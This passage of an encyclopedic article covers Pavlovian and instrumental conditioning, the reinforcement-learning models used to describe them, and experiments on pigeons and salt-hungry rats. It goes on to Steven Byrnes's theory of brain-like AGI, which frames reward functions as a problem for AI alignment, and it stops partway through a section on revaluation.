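# Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning in arguments about brain-like AGI and reward

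## The two kinds of conditioning and how they are modelled

Psychologists use the word "conditioning" for two ways in which experience changes an animal's behaviour. In Pavlovian (or classical) conditioning, an outcome such as food follows a cue such as a bell whatever the animal does, and the animal learns what the cue predicts. In instrumental (or operant) conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's action, and the animal learns what the action brings about. This sense of "instrumental" is unrelated to the "instrumental goals" of AI safety writing, which an agent pursues as means to something else. Many ideas in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system changes its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward, came from research on conditioning. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since used mathematical models from RL to model conditioning.

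### Dogs, cats and levers

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov measured learning by how much a dog salivated. He moved the opening of the dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek or chin to collect the saliva, and he kept the experimenter out of the dog's room because even the experimenter's blink could act as a cue. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a demonstration with a dog that had regularly heard a metronome before being fed. When the metronome sounded without food, saliva began to flow after 9 seconds, and the dog produced eleven drops in 45 seconds. It also turned towards the place where food usually appeared and licked its lips. Food in the mouth started the flow within 1 or 2 seconds.

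Food in the mouth is an unconditioned stimulus, meaning that it produces the response without training. The metronome is a conditioned stimulus, which produces the response only because food has followed it. Even the sight of meat is a conditioned stimulus. One of Pavlov's contemporaries raised puppies on milk alone, and they did not salivate at bread or meat until they had eaten it several times.

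Pavlov used "reinforcing" a conditioned reflex to mean following the cue with food. If the food stops, the response fades, which he called extinction. He sounded a metronome for 30 seconds every two minutes without giving food, and the saliva fell to 3 drops. Twenty-three minutes later, without any retraining, the same sound produced 6 drops. Pavlov concluded that extinction inhibits the reflex but leaves the underlying connection in place. This finding is a problem for some of the models below.

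The American psychologist Edward Thorndike had published his work on the other kind of learning in 1898. He shut hungry cats in small barred boxes with food in view outside. In the box that he labelled A, a pull on a wire loop opened the door. The cats squeezed, bit and clawed at everything until they hit the loop by accident. Cat number 12 needed 160 seconds to get out on its first trial, 30 on its second, 90 on its third and 7 on its twenty-fourth. In Thorndike's account, the pleasure of success "stamped in" the impulse that had led to it, while the useless impulses died away. The act did not have to make any sense as a means of escape. He let some cats out of another box whenever they licked themselves, and they came to lick as soon as he put them in. (The lick then dwindled to a quick turn of the head, and Thorndike admitted that he did not know why.)

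B. F. Skinner gave the animal a lever that it could press repeatedly for food, so that he could measure learning by the rate of pressing. Reinforcement now meant delivering food after a response, and extinction meant the decline in responding once the food stopped. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, published in American Scientist, describes the same effects in a pigeon that pecks a key. A single delivery of food straight after a peck makes a hungry pigeon peck faster, and disconnecting the food magazine brings the rate back to its original level or lower.

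Skinner (1935), in *Two Types of Conditioned Reflex and a Pseudo Type*, compared the lever press with Pavlov's salivation. The most telling difference is that the lever press "does not prepare for the reinforcing stimulus, it produces it". He imagined an animal that happens upon a new food and eats it. The next time the animal sees that food, it will salivate because of Pavlovian conditioning. But the saliva is useless unless the animal also seizes the food, which instrumental conditioning makes more likely.

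### Procedure and process

In instrumental conditioning, the experimenter makes the food depend on the animal's response, whereas in Pavlovian conditioning the food comes regardless of the response. This difference in procedure does not establish that the animal learns by two different processes, though writers on conditioning often assume that it does without noticing.

Skinner thought it highly improbable that the two types would reduce to one. So did the Polish researchers Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller, who had described the second type in 1928. In their reply to Skinner, Konorski and Miller (1937) held that the second type rests on a different mechanism in the cortex but needs Pavlovian conditioning in order to work. They disagreed with Skinner's view that the food strengthens a reflex the animal already has. They used a weak electric shock to make a dog lift its leg, and fed it each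 time. After a few feedings, the dog lifted its leg without any shock as soon as it found itself in the apparatus. The food had tied the movement to a new stimulus, the experimental situation, without strengthening the old reflex to shock.

In *The Many Faces of Pavlovian Conditioning*, Jozefowiez (2014) says Konorski and Miller defended a single process, but their own text contradicts this. More recently, he writes, psychologists have tended to treat both kinds of conditioning as products of one general ability to associate things that go together, mainly, he thinks, because they have lacked strong evidence to separate the two. Neuroscientists claim to have found such evidence in rats, sea slugs and fruit flies.

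Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020) explain in *A-learning* that it is hard to study either kind of conditioning alone, because each procedure tends to introduce the other's contingency. The animal can hardly tell which experiment it is in. A dog that salivates at a bell may find its food easier to chew or better tasting, which would be an instrumental reward for salivating. A rat that presses a lever sees the lever shortly before it gets food, which is a Pavlovian pairing. The type of response does not identify the kind of conditioning either. Konorski and Miller had declared it impossible to train a gland instrumentally, but later experimenters reinforced salivation instrumentally, and others changed lever pressing, the standard instrumental response, through Pavlovian contingencies.

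Jozefowiez goes further and asks whether Pavlovian conditioning is even one process. He points out that the term can mean a procedure (pairing a cue with an outcome), a phenomenon (the response that develops to the cue) or a process that explains the phenomenon. The procedure is uniform by definition, and researchers may have assumed without good reason that the process must be uniform too. The main argument for a single process is that the same variables govern learning in every Pavlovian procedure: the number of pairings, the delay between cue and outcome, and how much more likely the outcome is with the cue than without it. But any mechanism that finds reliable predictors would have to be sensitive to these variables. Separate learning mechanisms could therefore have converged, just as fish and dolphins have similar shapes because water imposes the same constraints on both.

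The timing and the brain regions involved also vary with what is learned. The best delay between cue and outcome is milliseconds when an animal learns to blink before a puff of air, and hours when it learns to avoid a taste that preceded illness. An animal can learn to fear a cue after a single pairing with something unpleasant. Blink conditioning involves the cerebellum, fear conditioning involves a system around the amygdala, and reward conditioning involves midbrain dopamine neurons. Patients with damage to the hippocampus can react emotionally to a cue for something unpleasant without being able to describe the relation between the two. Patients with damage to both amygdalae can describe the relation but show no emotional reaction.

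A defender of the single process can answer that all these regions might run the same algorithm at different speeds. Jozefowiez replies that theorists cannot agree on what the algorithm is, but this seems weak, since disagreement among theorists is poor evidence that brains use more than one. A brain-imaging study he cites is stronger evidence. Activity in the striatum, part of the reward system, rose when an outcome came unexpectedly and fell when an expected outcome failed to come, whereas activity in the amygdala tracked both kinds of surprise. He treats this as only an indication. Still, his recommendation to stop using "Pavlovian conditioning" as the name of a learning process looks sound, and he would extend it to operant conditioning. The useful question is then which mechanisms are at work in a given task. Answering that requires models precise enough to compare.

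### Learning from prediction errors

The simplest such model needs three quantities. V is the reward that the animal predicts when it meets the cue, r is the reward that arrives, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. After each trial the prediction changes as follows:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The difference r − V is the prediction error. Suppose a tone always precedes food, the food is worth r = 1, α = 0.5 and V starts at 0. On the first trial, the error is 1 and V rises to 0.5. On the second, the error is 0.5 and V rises to 0.75. On the third, the error is 0.25 and V rises to 0.875. Learning is fast while the food is a surprise and slows as the animal comes to expect it.

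*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) uses this rule and describes it as a simple instance of the model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In the full model, all the cues present contribute to a single prediction. If the tone already predicts the food when the experimenter adds a light, hardly any error is left to learn from, so the light gains almost no value. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

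When the food stops, r becomes 0 and the same rule lowers V from 0.875 to about 0.44 and then 0.22. The model thus treats extinction as unlearning. Nothing in the equation explains why the response doubled after a twenty-three-minute rest in Pavlov's metronome experiment. Jozefowiez describes a rival view, in which the old association survives and the animal learns a second, inhibitory one.

A more serious limit for any theory of action is that the rule deals with whole trials. It has no way to pass credit to an event that comes well before the reward. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed for machines, fills the gap by letting each situation learn from the one after it:

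V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. V is now a value function, a learned estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose a light now comes before the tone, which already has a value of 0.875, and γ is 0.9. No food arrives between light and tone, so r is 0, but the light's value still rises from 0 to about 0.39 because a valuable situation followed it. Over many repetitions, value moves back along the chain to the earliest reliable sign of food.

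Dopamine neurons in the midbrain produce something close to this error signal. At first they fire in bursts when a reward arrives, and after training they fire at the cue instead. If the reward then fails to come, their firing dips below its normal level. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly (2010), in *Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning*, report a broad consensus that these bursts drive learning in both Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning. They are less sure that the brain computes the signal by passing value back step by step. Basic versions of temporal-difference learning imply that the burst should move gradually backwards from reward to cue, but they find little or no sign of this in the recordings they reviewed.

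### Critic and actor

An animal that can predict reward still needs a way to choose actions. In the actor-critic design, which dates from 1983, a critic learns the value function and an actor stores how strongly the animal prefers each action in each situation. The critic's prediction error trains both. Suppose one of Thorndike's cats has escaped a few times, and its critic gives the inside of the box a value of 0.2 and the open door a value of 1. With γ at 0.9, clawing the loop produces an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7, which raises the value of the box and makes clawing more likely next time. Biting the bars leaves the cat in the box, so the error is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02 and biting becomes slightly less likely. The cat can learn from clawing the loop as soon as the door opens, before it reaches the food.

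If a light has accompanied food in the past, a rat will learn to press a lever that switches on the light, even if the lever never delivers food. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and Dayan and colleagues identify it as the basic mechanism by which actor-critic models learn to act for distant goals.

The usual textbook mapping treats Pavlovian learning as the critic, because it trains predictions, and instrumental learning as the actor, because it trains actions. One reason not to take this mapping literally is that ordinary experience trains both components at once, whatever the experimenter calls the procedure. In the model of Ghirlanda and colleagues, each step updates the value of a stimulus and the value of the response the animal has just made to it, using two equations of almost the same form. In this model, a lever gains value as a stimulus only if the animal presses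 it.

The other is that a Pavlovian procedure also produces behaviour, which is why Dayan and colleagues call the mapping "convenient, though fictive". An experimenter knows that a dog has learned about the bell only because the dog salivates, and a critic that outputs a single number doesn't explain why a dog salivates or a pigeon pecks. Those responses come from innate links between the prediction of food and particular actions, and an actor-critic model lacks these links unless someone adds them. The responses can also work against the animal's interests, as some experiments in the next section show.

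### Stored values and models of the world

RL researchers also distinguish between model-free and model-based learning, but this distinction does not match the one between Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning. A model-free learner chooses using stored values that it has built up from past rewards. All the rules above are model-free. A model-based learner stores what leads to what, and works out the value of an action at the moment of choice by predicting its consequences and estimating their current worth.

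Model-based and model-free learners behave differently after revaluation, a change in how much an outcome is worth to the animal. Suppose a hungry rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets and has stored a value of 0.875 for pressing. The experimenter then lets it eat until it is full, away from the lever. A model-based rat predicts that pressing will produce a pellet, which it no longer wants, so it has no motive to press. In a model-free rat, the stored value is still 0.875. That number summarises past rewards without recording what they were, so eating until full does not change it. Only a new press followed by an unwanted pellet can produce a prediction error, and one such press would lower the value only to about 0.44.

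Looking up a stored value takes much less computation than searching through possible futures. Dayan and colleagues had proposed in earlier work that animals use both methods for instrumental behaviour and rely on whichever is more trustworthy at the time. Search makes better use of limited experience and mostly guides behaviour early in training, while stored values guide it later as habits. For Pavlovian conditioning, they reported an open debate about how far a cue's value changes with the animal's bodily state without new learning.

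AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. The distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning entered this field through the idea of brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and thinks by principles similar to the human brain's. Such a system would have a reward function, a rule that sets how much reward each situation yields, as innate drives do in animals. Its designers would need to know what motives that function would produce, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has developed a theory of the brain focused on that problem.

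## Experiments on animals and simulated agents

If predicting food innately triggers certain actions, an animal should keep performing them even when they prevent it from getting the food. Experimenters test this with omission training, in which they withhold the reward whenever the animal responds.

### Pigeons that peck at the cost of their food

Autoshaping grew out of a shortcut for training pigeons. In 1968 Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins lit a small disc on the wall, called a key, and then gave the pigeon grain whether or not it had pecked the key. Of their 70 birds, 68 pecked it within 160 trials, and most began between trials 20 and 40, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*. Pigeons did not reliably start pecking in control groups where the light did not precede the food. Autoshaping produces steady pecking sooner than rewarding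 the pecks does.

Williams and Williams (1969) then changed the procedure so that a peck at the lit key turned it off and cancelled the grain for that trial. Most of the pigeons kept pecking, though less than under autoshaping. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) reports that only one pigeon in the first experiment, P19, collected more than 90% of the available food.

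Pecking might still have had a hidden reward. On trials without a peck, the key went dark just as the grain arrived. Darkness could therefore have become rewarding, and a peck brought it on at once. Schwartz (1972), in *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking*, tested this by leaving the light on until the grain was no longer available. For two of his four pigeons, a peck still turned the light off. For the other two, the light stayed on for its full six seconds whatever they did. If darkness had been the reward, pecking should have fallen well below the earlier levels. Instead, the four birds pecked on 47%, 50%, 65% and 66% of trials, and 10 of the 13 pigeons in the original study had pecked less than any of them. Four birds is a small sample, but the result clearly contradicted the prediction.

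The pigeons did learn something about the consequences of pecking. In another of Williams and Williams's experiments, a second key lit up alongside the first, and pecking it had no effect. The birds mostly pecked the second key, and when the experimenters swapped the keys' roles, the birds soon switched. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared a red key, where pecking cancelled the food, with a white key, where food came just as often regardless of pecking. They concluded that pigeons are sensitive to the omission rule even though it does not stop them pecking.

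A pigeon's key pecks may also be of two kinds, which look like one response but have different causes. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured how long the beak stayed on the key. Rewarding some pecks and not others changed the frequency of long pecks but not of short ones. They proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal way of feeding, while the consequences of pecking control the long ones.

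Researchers dispute how strong the effect is. Sanabria and colleagues ran a similar procedure and found that pecking dropped to about the level seen in ordinary extinction. Unlike in the original experiment, their key stayed lit for a fixed time. This difference cannot fully explain the result, because two of Schwartz's birds also had a key that stayed lit, and they pecked on about two thirds of trials. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that individual pigeons differ and that Sanabria's birds resembled P19. This is plausible, but they support it with simulations rather than a test on pigeons.

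### Innate responses against learned values

An ordinary RL model treats pecking and waiting as two arbitrary options and learns to choose the one that earns reward, so it should stop pecking except for an occasional random try. Dayan and colleagues reproduce the persistent pecking by adding an innate preference to such a model.

Their simulated pigeon uses the prediction-error rule to learn three quantities. V is the average reward per trial, and Q(wait) and Q(peck) are the average rewards that follow each action. The strength of each tendency is then:

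wait: (1 − ω)(Q(wait) − V)

peck: (1 − ω)(Q(peck) − V) + ωV

The difference Q − V measures how much better an action is than the bird's average result. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets the influence of the innate response. The term ωV makes the urge to peck grow with the amount of food the bird expects, whatever pecking brings. The probability of waiting depends on the difference between the two tendencies:

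P(wait) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ[(1 − ω)(Q(wait) − Q(peck)) − ωV]))

A larger μ makes the bird choose the stronger tendency more consistently.

Suppose the bird has learned that waiting always brings food and pecking never does, so that Q(wait) is 1 and Q(peck) is 0. V then equals the share of trials on which the bird waits. With μ = 5 and ω = 0.2, behaviour settles at waiting on about 95% of trials. With ω = 0.8, the bird waits on only about 38% and pecks on the rest. The learned advantage of waiting then contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while the innate urge to peck contributes 0.8 × 0.38, or about 0.3. The bird still waits on some trials because each peck loses it food, which lowers V and weakens the urge, until waiting brings food and strengthens the urge again.

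A pecking rate of 62% lies within the range of Schwartz's four pigeons, but this supports the model only weakly, because Dayan and colleagues chose the values of ω to illustrate the effect and did not fit them to any bird. They expect ω to be high in nature, since evolution has presumably selected responses that usually work.

In this model of the pigeon, both terms aim at the same grain and use the same estimate of how much is coming. They conflict because the Pavlovian part can pursue the grain only through a few rigid actions, mostly approach and withdrawal. Dayan and colleagues cite the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's observation of dogs that faced food across a bent fence. Dogs released far from the food ran round the fence and ate, but those released close to it ran straight at the fence and failed. They also cite chicks that could not learn to run away from food when that was the only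 way to reach it.

### A disgusting cue that becomes attractive

The pigeon experiments concern the choice of action and don't show how the animal works out what a cue is worth. In the previous section's models, this value is a stored summary of past outcomes. Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* by training rats on a cue and then changing what the rats needed.

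Researchers trained 12 female rats with metal levers that came out of the wall as a sound played. Touching a lever did not affect what followed. One lever preceded a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, through a tube into the rat's mouth. A second preceded sugar solution and a third preceded nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

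After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it over 1,000% more than on any earlier day, although they had not yet tasted the salt solution in the new state. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers generally.

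Later that day the rats tasted the salt and licked their lips and paws as they would for sugar. This did not make the lever more attractive. After the rats had had free access to salt for about five days, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the 9% solution again.

A stored value cannot explain the rats' first approach to the lever, because that value would still have been negative when the lever next appeared. The rats must have remembered something about the outcome itself, such as its salty taste, and reassessed it based on their current state.

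Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out later rewards, a cue's pull is roughly r + log κ, where r is the learned value and κ represents the current state of the brain's motivational circuits. When the rat is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If r is −1 and salt hunger raises log κ to 2, the pull becomes +1. The formula describes the change more than it explains it, because it does not determine how large κ should become. A general rise in κ would also have made the sugar lever more attractive, so κ must depend on the remembered taste.

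In 21 other rats, the experimenters measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. Salt hunger together with the lever raised Fos by up to 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum involved in motivation. Salt hunger alone produced smaller rises in fewer regions. These results suggest where the brain combines the cue with the bodily state, but the four groups were small and Fos only marks activity, so the experiment does not establish that these regions caused the approach.

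The behavioural result also has limits. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have taught the rats that levers can be attractive. The rats may also have already learned the value of salt in ordinary life, if their feed tasted slightly salty and they were sometimes a little short of salt.

### Thirsty rats and sugar-water

Robinson and Berridge noted that in some instrumental experiments, rats had failed to revalue salt until they tasted it while salt-deprived. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes contrasts Robinson and Berridge's own finding with a similar instrumental result from Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who reviewed their experiments in 2002. Dickinson and Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty but not hungry, and disconnected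 the lever and chain so that the rats could learn nothing new from the results. The thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain.

Another group of rats had received sugar-water and pellets beforehand, in sessions without a lever or chain. Some were hungry in those sessions, and they behaved in the test like the rats just described. The rats that had been thirsty pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. They had learned from drinking sugar-water while thirsty that it is good in that state. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

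This complicates the use of revaluation to tell model-based from model-free learning, because an animal can plan with an accurate model of the world and still act on an outdated estimate of the outcome's worth. The rats that had drunk sugar-water while thirsty had never pressed the lever while thirsty, so they could not have stored a high value for pressing in that state. They must have known that the lever brings sugar-water and combined this with what they had learned about drinking it. The other rats may have known just as well what the lever did, but not what sugar-water was worth to a thirsty animal.

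The two experiments don't by themselves establish that Pavlovian responses follow bodily needs at once while instrumental responses have to wait for incentive learning, because they also differ in other ways. One used salt, which arrived the instant the lever withdrew, while the other used sugar-water, which the rats could reach only by walking to a dispenser and opening a flap. The choice of salt probably doesn't explain the different results, since the literature that Robinson and Berridge cite includes instrumental experiments in which rats needed to taste salt again.

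Opening the flap to the food dispenser provides better evidence. It is also an instrumental response, yet Balleine's 1992 study found that it changed immediately with hunger. Rats trained hungry and tested full, without incentive learning, kept pressing the lever but did not go into the dispenser. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but often went in. The smell of food at the flap might have caused the difference. In a 1995 follow-up, however, incentive learning again mattered only slightly for actions with almost immediate results and more for actions further from the outcome. Distance from the food therefore predicts these results better than whether the procedure is called Pavlovian or instrumental, and Byrnes bases his own explanation on that distance.

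Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon and vomited that evening after drinking too much wine. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find watermelon, and he felt nauseous only when he saw the fruit. This is an anecdote, but it has the same pattern as the lever and the flap, in that the idea of watermelon was enough to start him walking and the aversion appeared near the end.

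Very dilute sugar-water produced another exception. Shipley and Colwill (1996) found that thirsty rats favoured the sugar-water response without any special experience, and Dickinson and Balleine got the same result when they too used a weaker solution. They suggested that weak sugar-water tastes like plain water to a rat. Every rat has drunk water when thirsty, so the incentive learning would have happened long before the experiment. If so, a reassessment that appears innate can come from earlier learning, which makes the possible role of salty feed in Robinson and Berridge's experiment harder to dismiss.

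### Pressing for salt without knowing what the lever does

An experiment that Dickinson and Nicholas published in 1983 at first looks like a clear exception to the rule about distance. Rats had to walk from a lever to a drink dispenser, yet they pressed the lever more as soon as they became salt-deprived, without having tasted salt in that state.

In Byrnes's simplified version of the design, a cage had saltwater behind one door and plain water behind another. For half the rats, pressing a lever opened the saltwater door, while the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. The other half had the opposite arrangement. Both doors opened equally often overall, so the groups differed in what the lever did but not in how much salt they encountered.

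The experimenters then disconnected the lever, sealed the doors and induced salt hunger. Rats pressed equally often whether their presses had previously brought salt or plain water. Pressing did rise with salt hunger and with the number of times the rats had encountered saltwater, which suggests that the measure was sensitive enough to detect a difference.

The extra pressing therefore did not depend on knowing that the lever brings salt. A better explanation is that the rats had associated the whole cage with salt. When they were hungry for salt, that association excited them, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on. A Pavlovian association can thus raise the rate of an instrumental response. An experimenter who had trained only the rats whose lever produced salt would easily have mistaken this effect for planning.

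### Simulated agents

In a simulation, researchers can switch a Pavlovian component on or off while keeping everything else the same. Dayan and colleagues did this in a maze of 8 by 12 squares with food just inside a fence. Their agent already knew good routes to the food. They then turned on a light elsewhere in the maze, treated it as if it had previously accompanied food, and gave the agent an innate tendency to approach it.

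With a low ω, the agent mostly kept to its route. At intermediate values, the light diverted it from only some starting points, and at high values the light drew it in from almost anywhere. A light close to the food could have helped the agent instead. Lesaint and colleagues expect such cooperation to be the normal case in nature, where a predator gains by reacting to its prey's shadow before the whole animal comes into view. Simulations of this kind can show when a built-in response helps an agent and when it hinders it, but the results hold for the environment and weights that the programmer chose. In the maze, for instance, the light and the food had the same nominal value, and the agent did no learning.

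It is harder to settle in this way whether animals have a separate Pavlovian mechanism, because quite different programs reproduce the same behaviour. In Dayan's simulated pigeon, an innate bias competes with stored action values. Lesaint and colleagues combine a planner, which calculates that pecking loses food, with a second system that assigns values to individual objects such as the key. When the second system has a large weight, the simulated birds lose almost half of the 50 rewards in a session. With a small weight, they soon stop pecking, like P19. Birds in the same model also move their pecks to a harmless key, because food follows that key whether or not they peck it. Lesaint and colleagues set the parameters by hand and aimed only for a qualitative match.

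Ghirlanda and colleagues reproduce omission training with their single model of both kinds of conditioning. When an animal meets stimulus s, makes response b and then meets stimulus s′, the stimulus value w and the response value v change by:

Δw(s) = α₁[u(s′) + w(s′) − w(s)]

Δv(s→b) = α₂[u(s′) + w(s′) − v(s→b)]

Here u is the innate worth of a stimulus, and α₁ and α₂ are learning rates. The animal is more likely to make a response with a higher v. Ghirlanda and colleagues report that the model also reproduces autoshaping and several effects of revaluation, including differences between responses near to a reward and far from it. The equations suggest that these differences arise because a change in u directly affects the value of whatever comes just before the outcome, but affects the value of earlier responses only through further experience.

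The salt experiment is harder for these equations to explain. Salt hunger can raise u for the taste of salt, but w for the lever stays negative until the rat meets the salt again. To explain why the rat approaches the lever the first time it appears while the rat is salt-hungry, the equations need another assumption, for example that the lever already evokes part of the taste. A single model may still be right, but fitting omission training does not establish that.

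Experiments could distinguish between the models where their predictions differ. Dayan and colleagues expect Pavlovian responses to interfere more with habits than with planned actions, because a planner can foresee the harm those responses do. They propose testing this with brain lesions known to shift the balance between habit and planning.

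## Byrnes's theory: bodily predictions and valence

The single-learner equations could explain the salt experiment only if we assume that the lever already evokes part of the taste. Byrnes builds his theory around a similar assumption. In his account, the rat's brain learns to predict salt separately from learning whether things are going well, and an innate circuit sets the value of salt according to the body's current state.

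He first tried to explain the experiment in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which offered three guesses about how innate reward circuits could detect that a rat is thinking of salt. He has since marked that post as deprecated because of "lots of mistakes and confusions", and refers readers to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). He presents the general theory in a series of fifteen posts on the safety of brain-like AGI, which he revised in 2026. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists the main changes.

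### Learned circuits and innate ones

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that learn from scratch and parts that don't. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of the series, he calls the parts that learn from scratch the Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections start out random, so its early outputs are useless to the animal and improve only with experience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites his rough estimate that 96% of the brain learns from scratch.

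The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes compares its circuits to business logic in software, such as a line of tax software that attaches a certain form whenever a company is in Texas. The genome encodes similar rules. When the animal is cold, it gets goosebumps. When it is underfed, it feels hunger, its fertility falls, and its cortex starts to receive reward for getting food. The rules that issue reward make up the animal's reward function.

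An innate rule needs an input whose meaning is fixed before birth. Mice run from a dark blob that expands overhead, since it may be a bird. The visual cortex might learn to recognise such blobs, but the genome cannot specify which cortical neurons will do so, so it cannot wire them to the circuit for running away. Byrnes concludes that the Steering Subsystem needs its own sensory processing. Vertebrates do have a second visual centre in the brainstem, and taste and smell signals also take two routes. In fruit flies, odour signals go both to a learning centre and to a separate region.

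The salt experiment raises the same difficulty. A genome can contain the rule that salt is good when the body lacks it, but not a rule about a metal lever that came out of a wall last month.

### From a thought to an action

Thought Assessors connect the two subsystems. Each is a learned circuit, usually in the striatum or a neighbouring region such as the amygdala, that predicts one signal of the Steering Subsystem from the animal's current thought, a term that covers perceptions, memories and plans. One Thought Assessor predicts valence, the brain's overall assessment of whether the thought is good. Hundreds of others make visceral predictions about specific bodily reactions such as salivation, goosebumps or nausea. Byrnes estimates that in rodents the valence predictor fills perhaps 20% of the extended striatum, while each visceral predictor fills a tiny fraction of one percent.

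Suppose a man sitting downstairs feels cold. One cycle of the model runs as follows:

1. His cortex produces a thought, that of going upstairs to put on a sweater.
2. The Thought Assessors score it. The predicted valence is high, because sweaters have felt good before when he was cold.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines these scores with its own information about pain, temperature and hunger. It has no direct evidence about the sweater yet, so it accepts the predicted valence and sends it back as the actual valence.
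4. Because the actual valence is positive, the thought persists and controls his muscles, and he climbs the stairs. With a negative valence, the thought would have faded and his cortex would have produced another.

Once the sweater is on, warmth on the skin gives the Steering Subsystem direct evidence, and the subsystem then overrides the prediction with its own value. Pain on the stairs would also have caused an override, but in the opposite direction.

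The valence predictor learns in both situations, by the prediction-error rule with actual valence in place of reward. During an override, an innate circuit supplies the actual valence, and the predictor learns from a real outcome. The rest of the time, the actual valence is the predictor's own next guess, so earlier guesses move towards later ones, as in temporal-difference learning. Byrnes has the predictor estimate the next override, whereas the textbook RL version estimates the sum of all future rewards. His reason is an everyday impression that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for 20, and he doesn't think much depends on it.

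More importantly, the predictor learns about ideas, and the idea of fetching the sweater stays active in the man's mind from the first stair until he puts it on. Credit can therefore attach to the whole plan after one success, without passing back through every step. That would fit the recordings reviewed by Hazy and colleagues, in which the dopamine burst showed little or no sign of moving gradually backwards from the reward to the cue.

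Visceral predictors learn from their own signals and control reactions that do not depend on valence. People can't salivate at will the way they can wiggle a thumb, but many can cry on demand by picturing something sad. In Byrnes's model, imagining it activates cortical neurons that the crying predictor has learned to respond to.

### Translating Pavlov and Thorndike

In this scheme, Pavlovian conditioning is roughly a visceral Thought Assessor learning from experience. An unconditioned stimulus is a situation that triggers an innate reaction through the Steering Subsystem's own senses, and this reaction also supplies the teaching signal. A conditioned stimulus is a situation that reliably makes the animal think of something a visceral Thought Assessor has learned to respond to.

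In this wording, the learning attaches to the dog's thought of the bell rather than to the bell itself. Byrnes grants that psychologists know that reactions depend on what is in the animal's head, but he thinks their vocabulary still steers them towards stimuli that an experimenter can see and control. A thought can include a plan just as it can include a sound or a light, so the thought "I'm opening the window" can acquire a visceral prediction in the same way as a tone. If so, the same mechanism underlies learning about cues and learning about actions, which is why Byrnes suspects that the distinction is more useful for describing experiments than for explaining how the rat learns.

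Byrnes still finds that the two kinds of conditioning roughly correspond to two kinds of prediction. Pavlovian experiments mostly involve visceral predictions, and instrumental ones mostly involve valence predictions, because voluntary action requires positive valence. He identifies the critic with the valence predictor, which puts it on the instrumental side. The textbook mapping puts the critic on the Pavlovian side because it separates predicting from acting, whereas Byrnes separates predictions by what is being predicted. Because each visceral predictor is connected to its own innate reaction, his arrangement also explains the dog's saliva, which the textbook critic does not.

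The correspondence fails when a voluntary action gets its valence from a source other than the valence predictor. A rat that has never mated has had no chance to learn that mating is good. Byrnes suggests that when the idea of mating occurs to the rat, visceral predictions lead the Steering Subsystem to issue positive valence, and the rat acts on the idea.

Byrnes also disputes how psychologists classify some behaviour. In a 1960 experiment by Gonzalez and Diamond, rats walked down a hallway to an empty box. The experimenters later put them directly into the same box with food in it, and on the next run the rats hurried down the hallway. The psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh attributed this to a Pavlovian link between box and food, since running had never brought the rats anything. Byrnes says that the rats imagined food at the end, liked the idea and ran to get it, and that this is instrumental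 by any sensible definition.

He gives the same answer to an experiment by Logan in which rats got food only if they arrived late enough, yet ran too fast at least half the time. Logan's procedure resembles omission training, because the rats lost their food by running fast, as the pigeons lost theirs by pecking. The answer is less convincing here, because the thought of food explains why the rats ran but not why so many failed to slow down.

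### Two routes to revaluation

A change in bodily need can alter valence by changing the valence predictor's output or by changing how the Steering Subsystem responds to the same visceral prediction.

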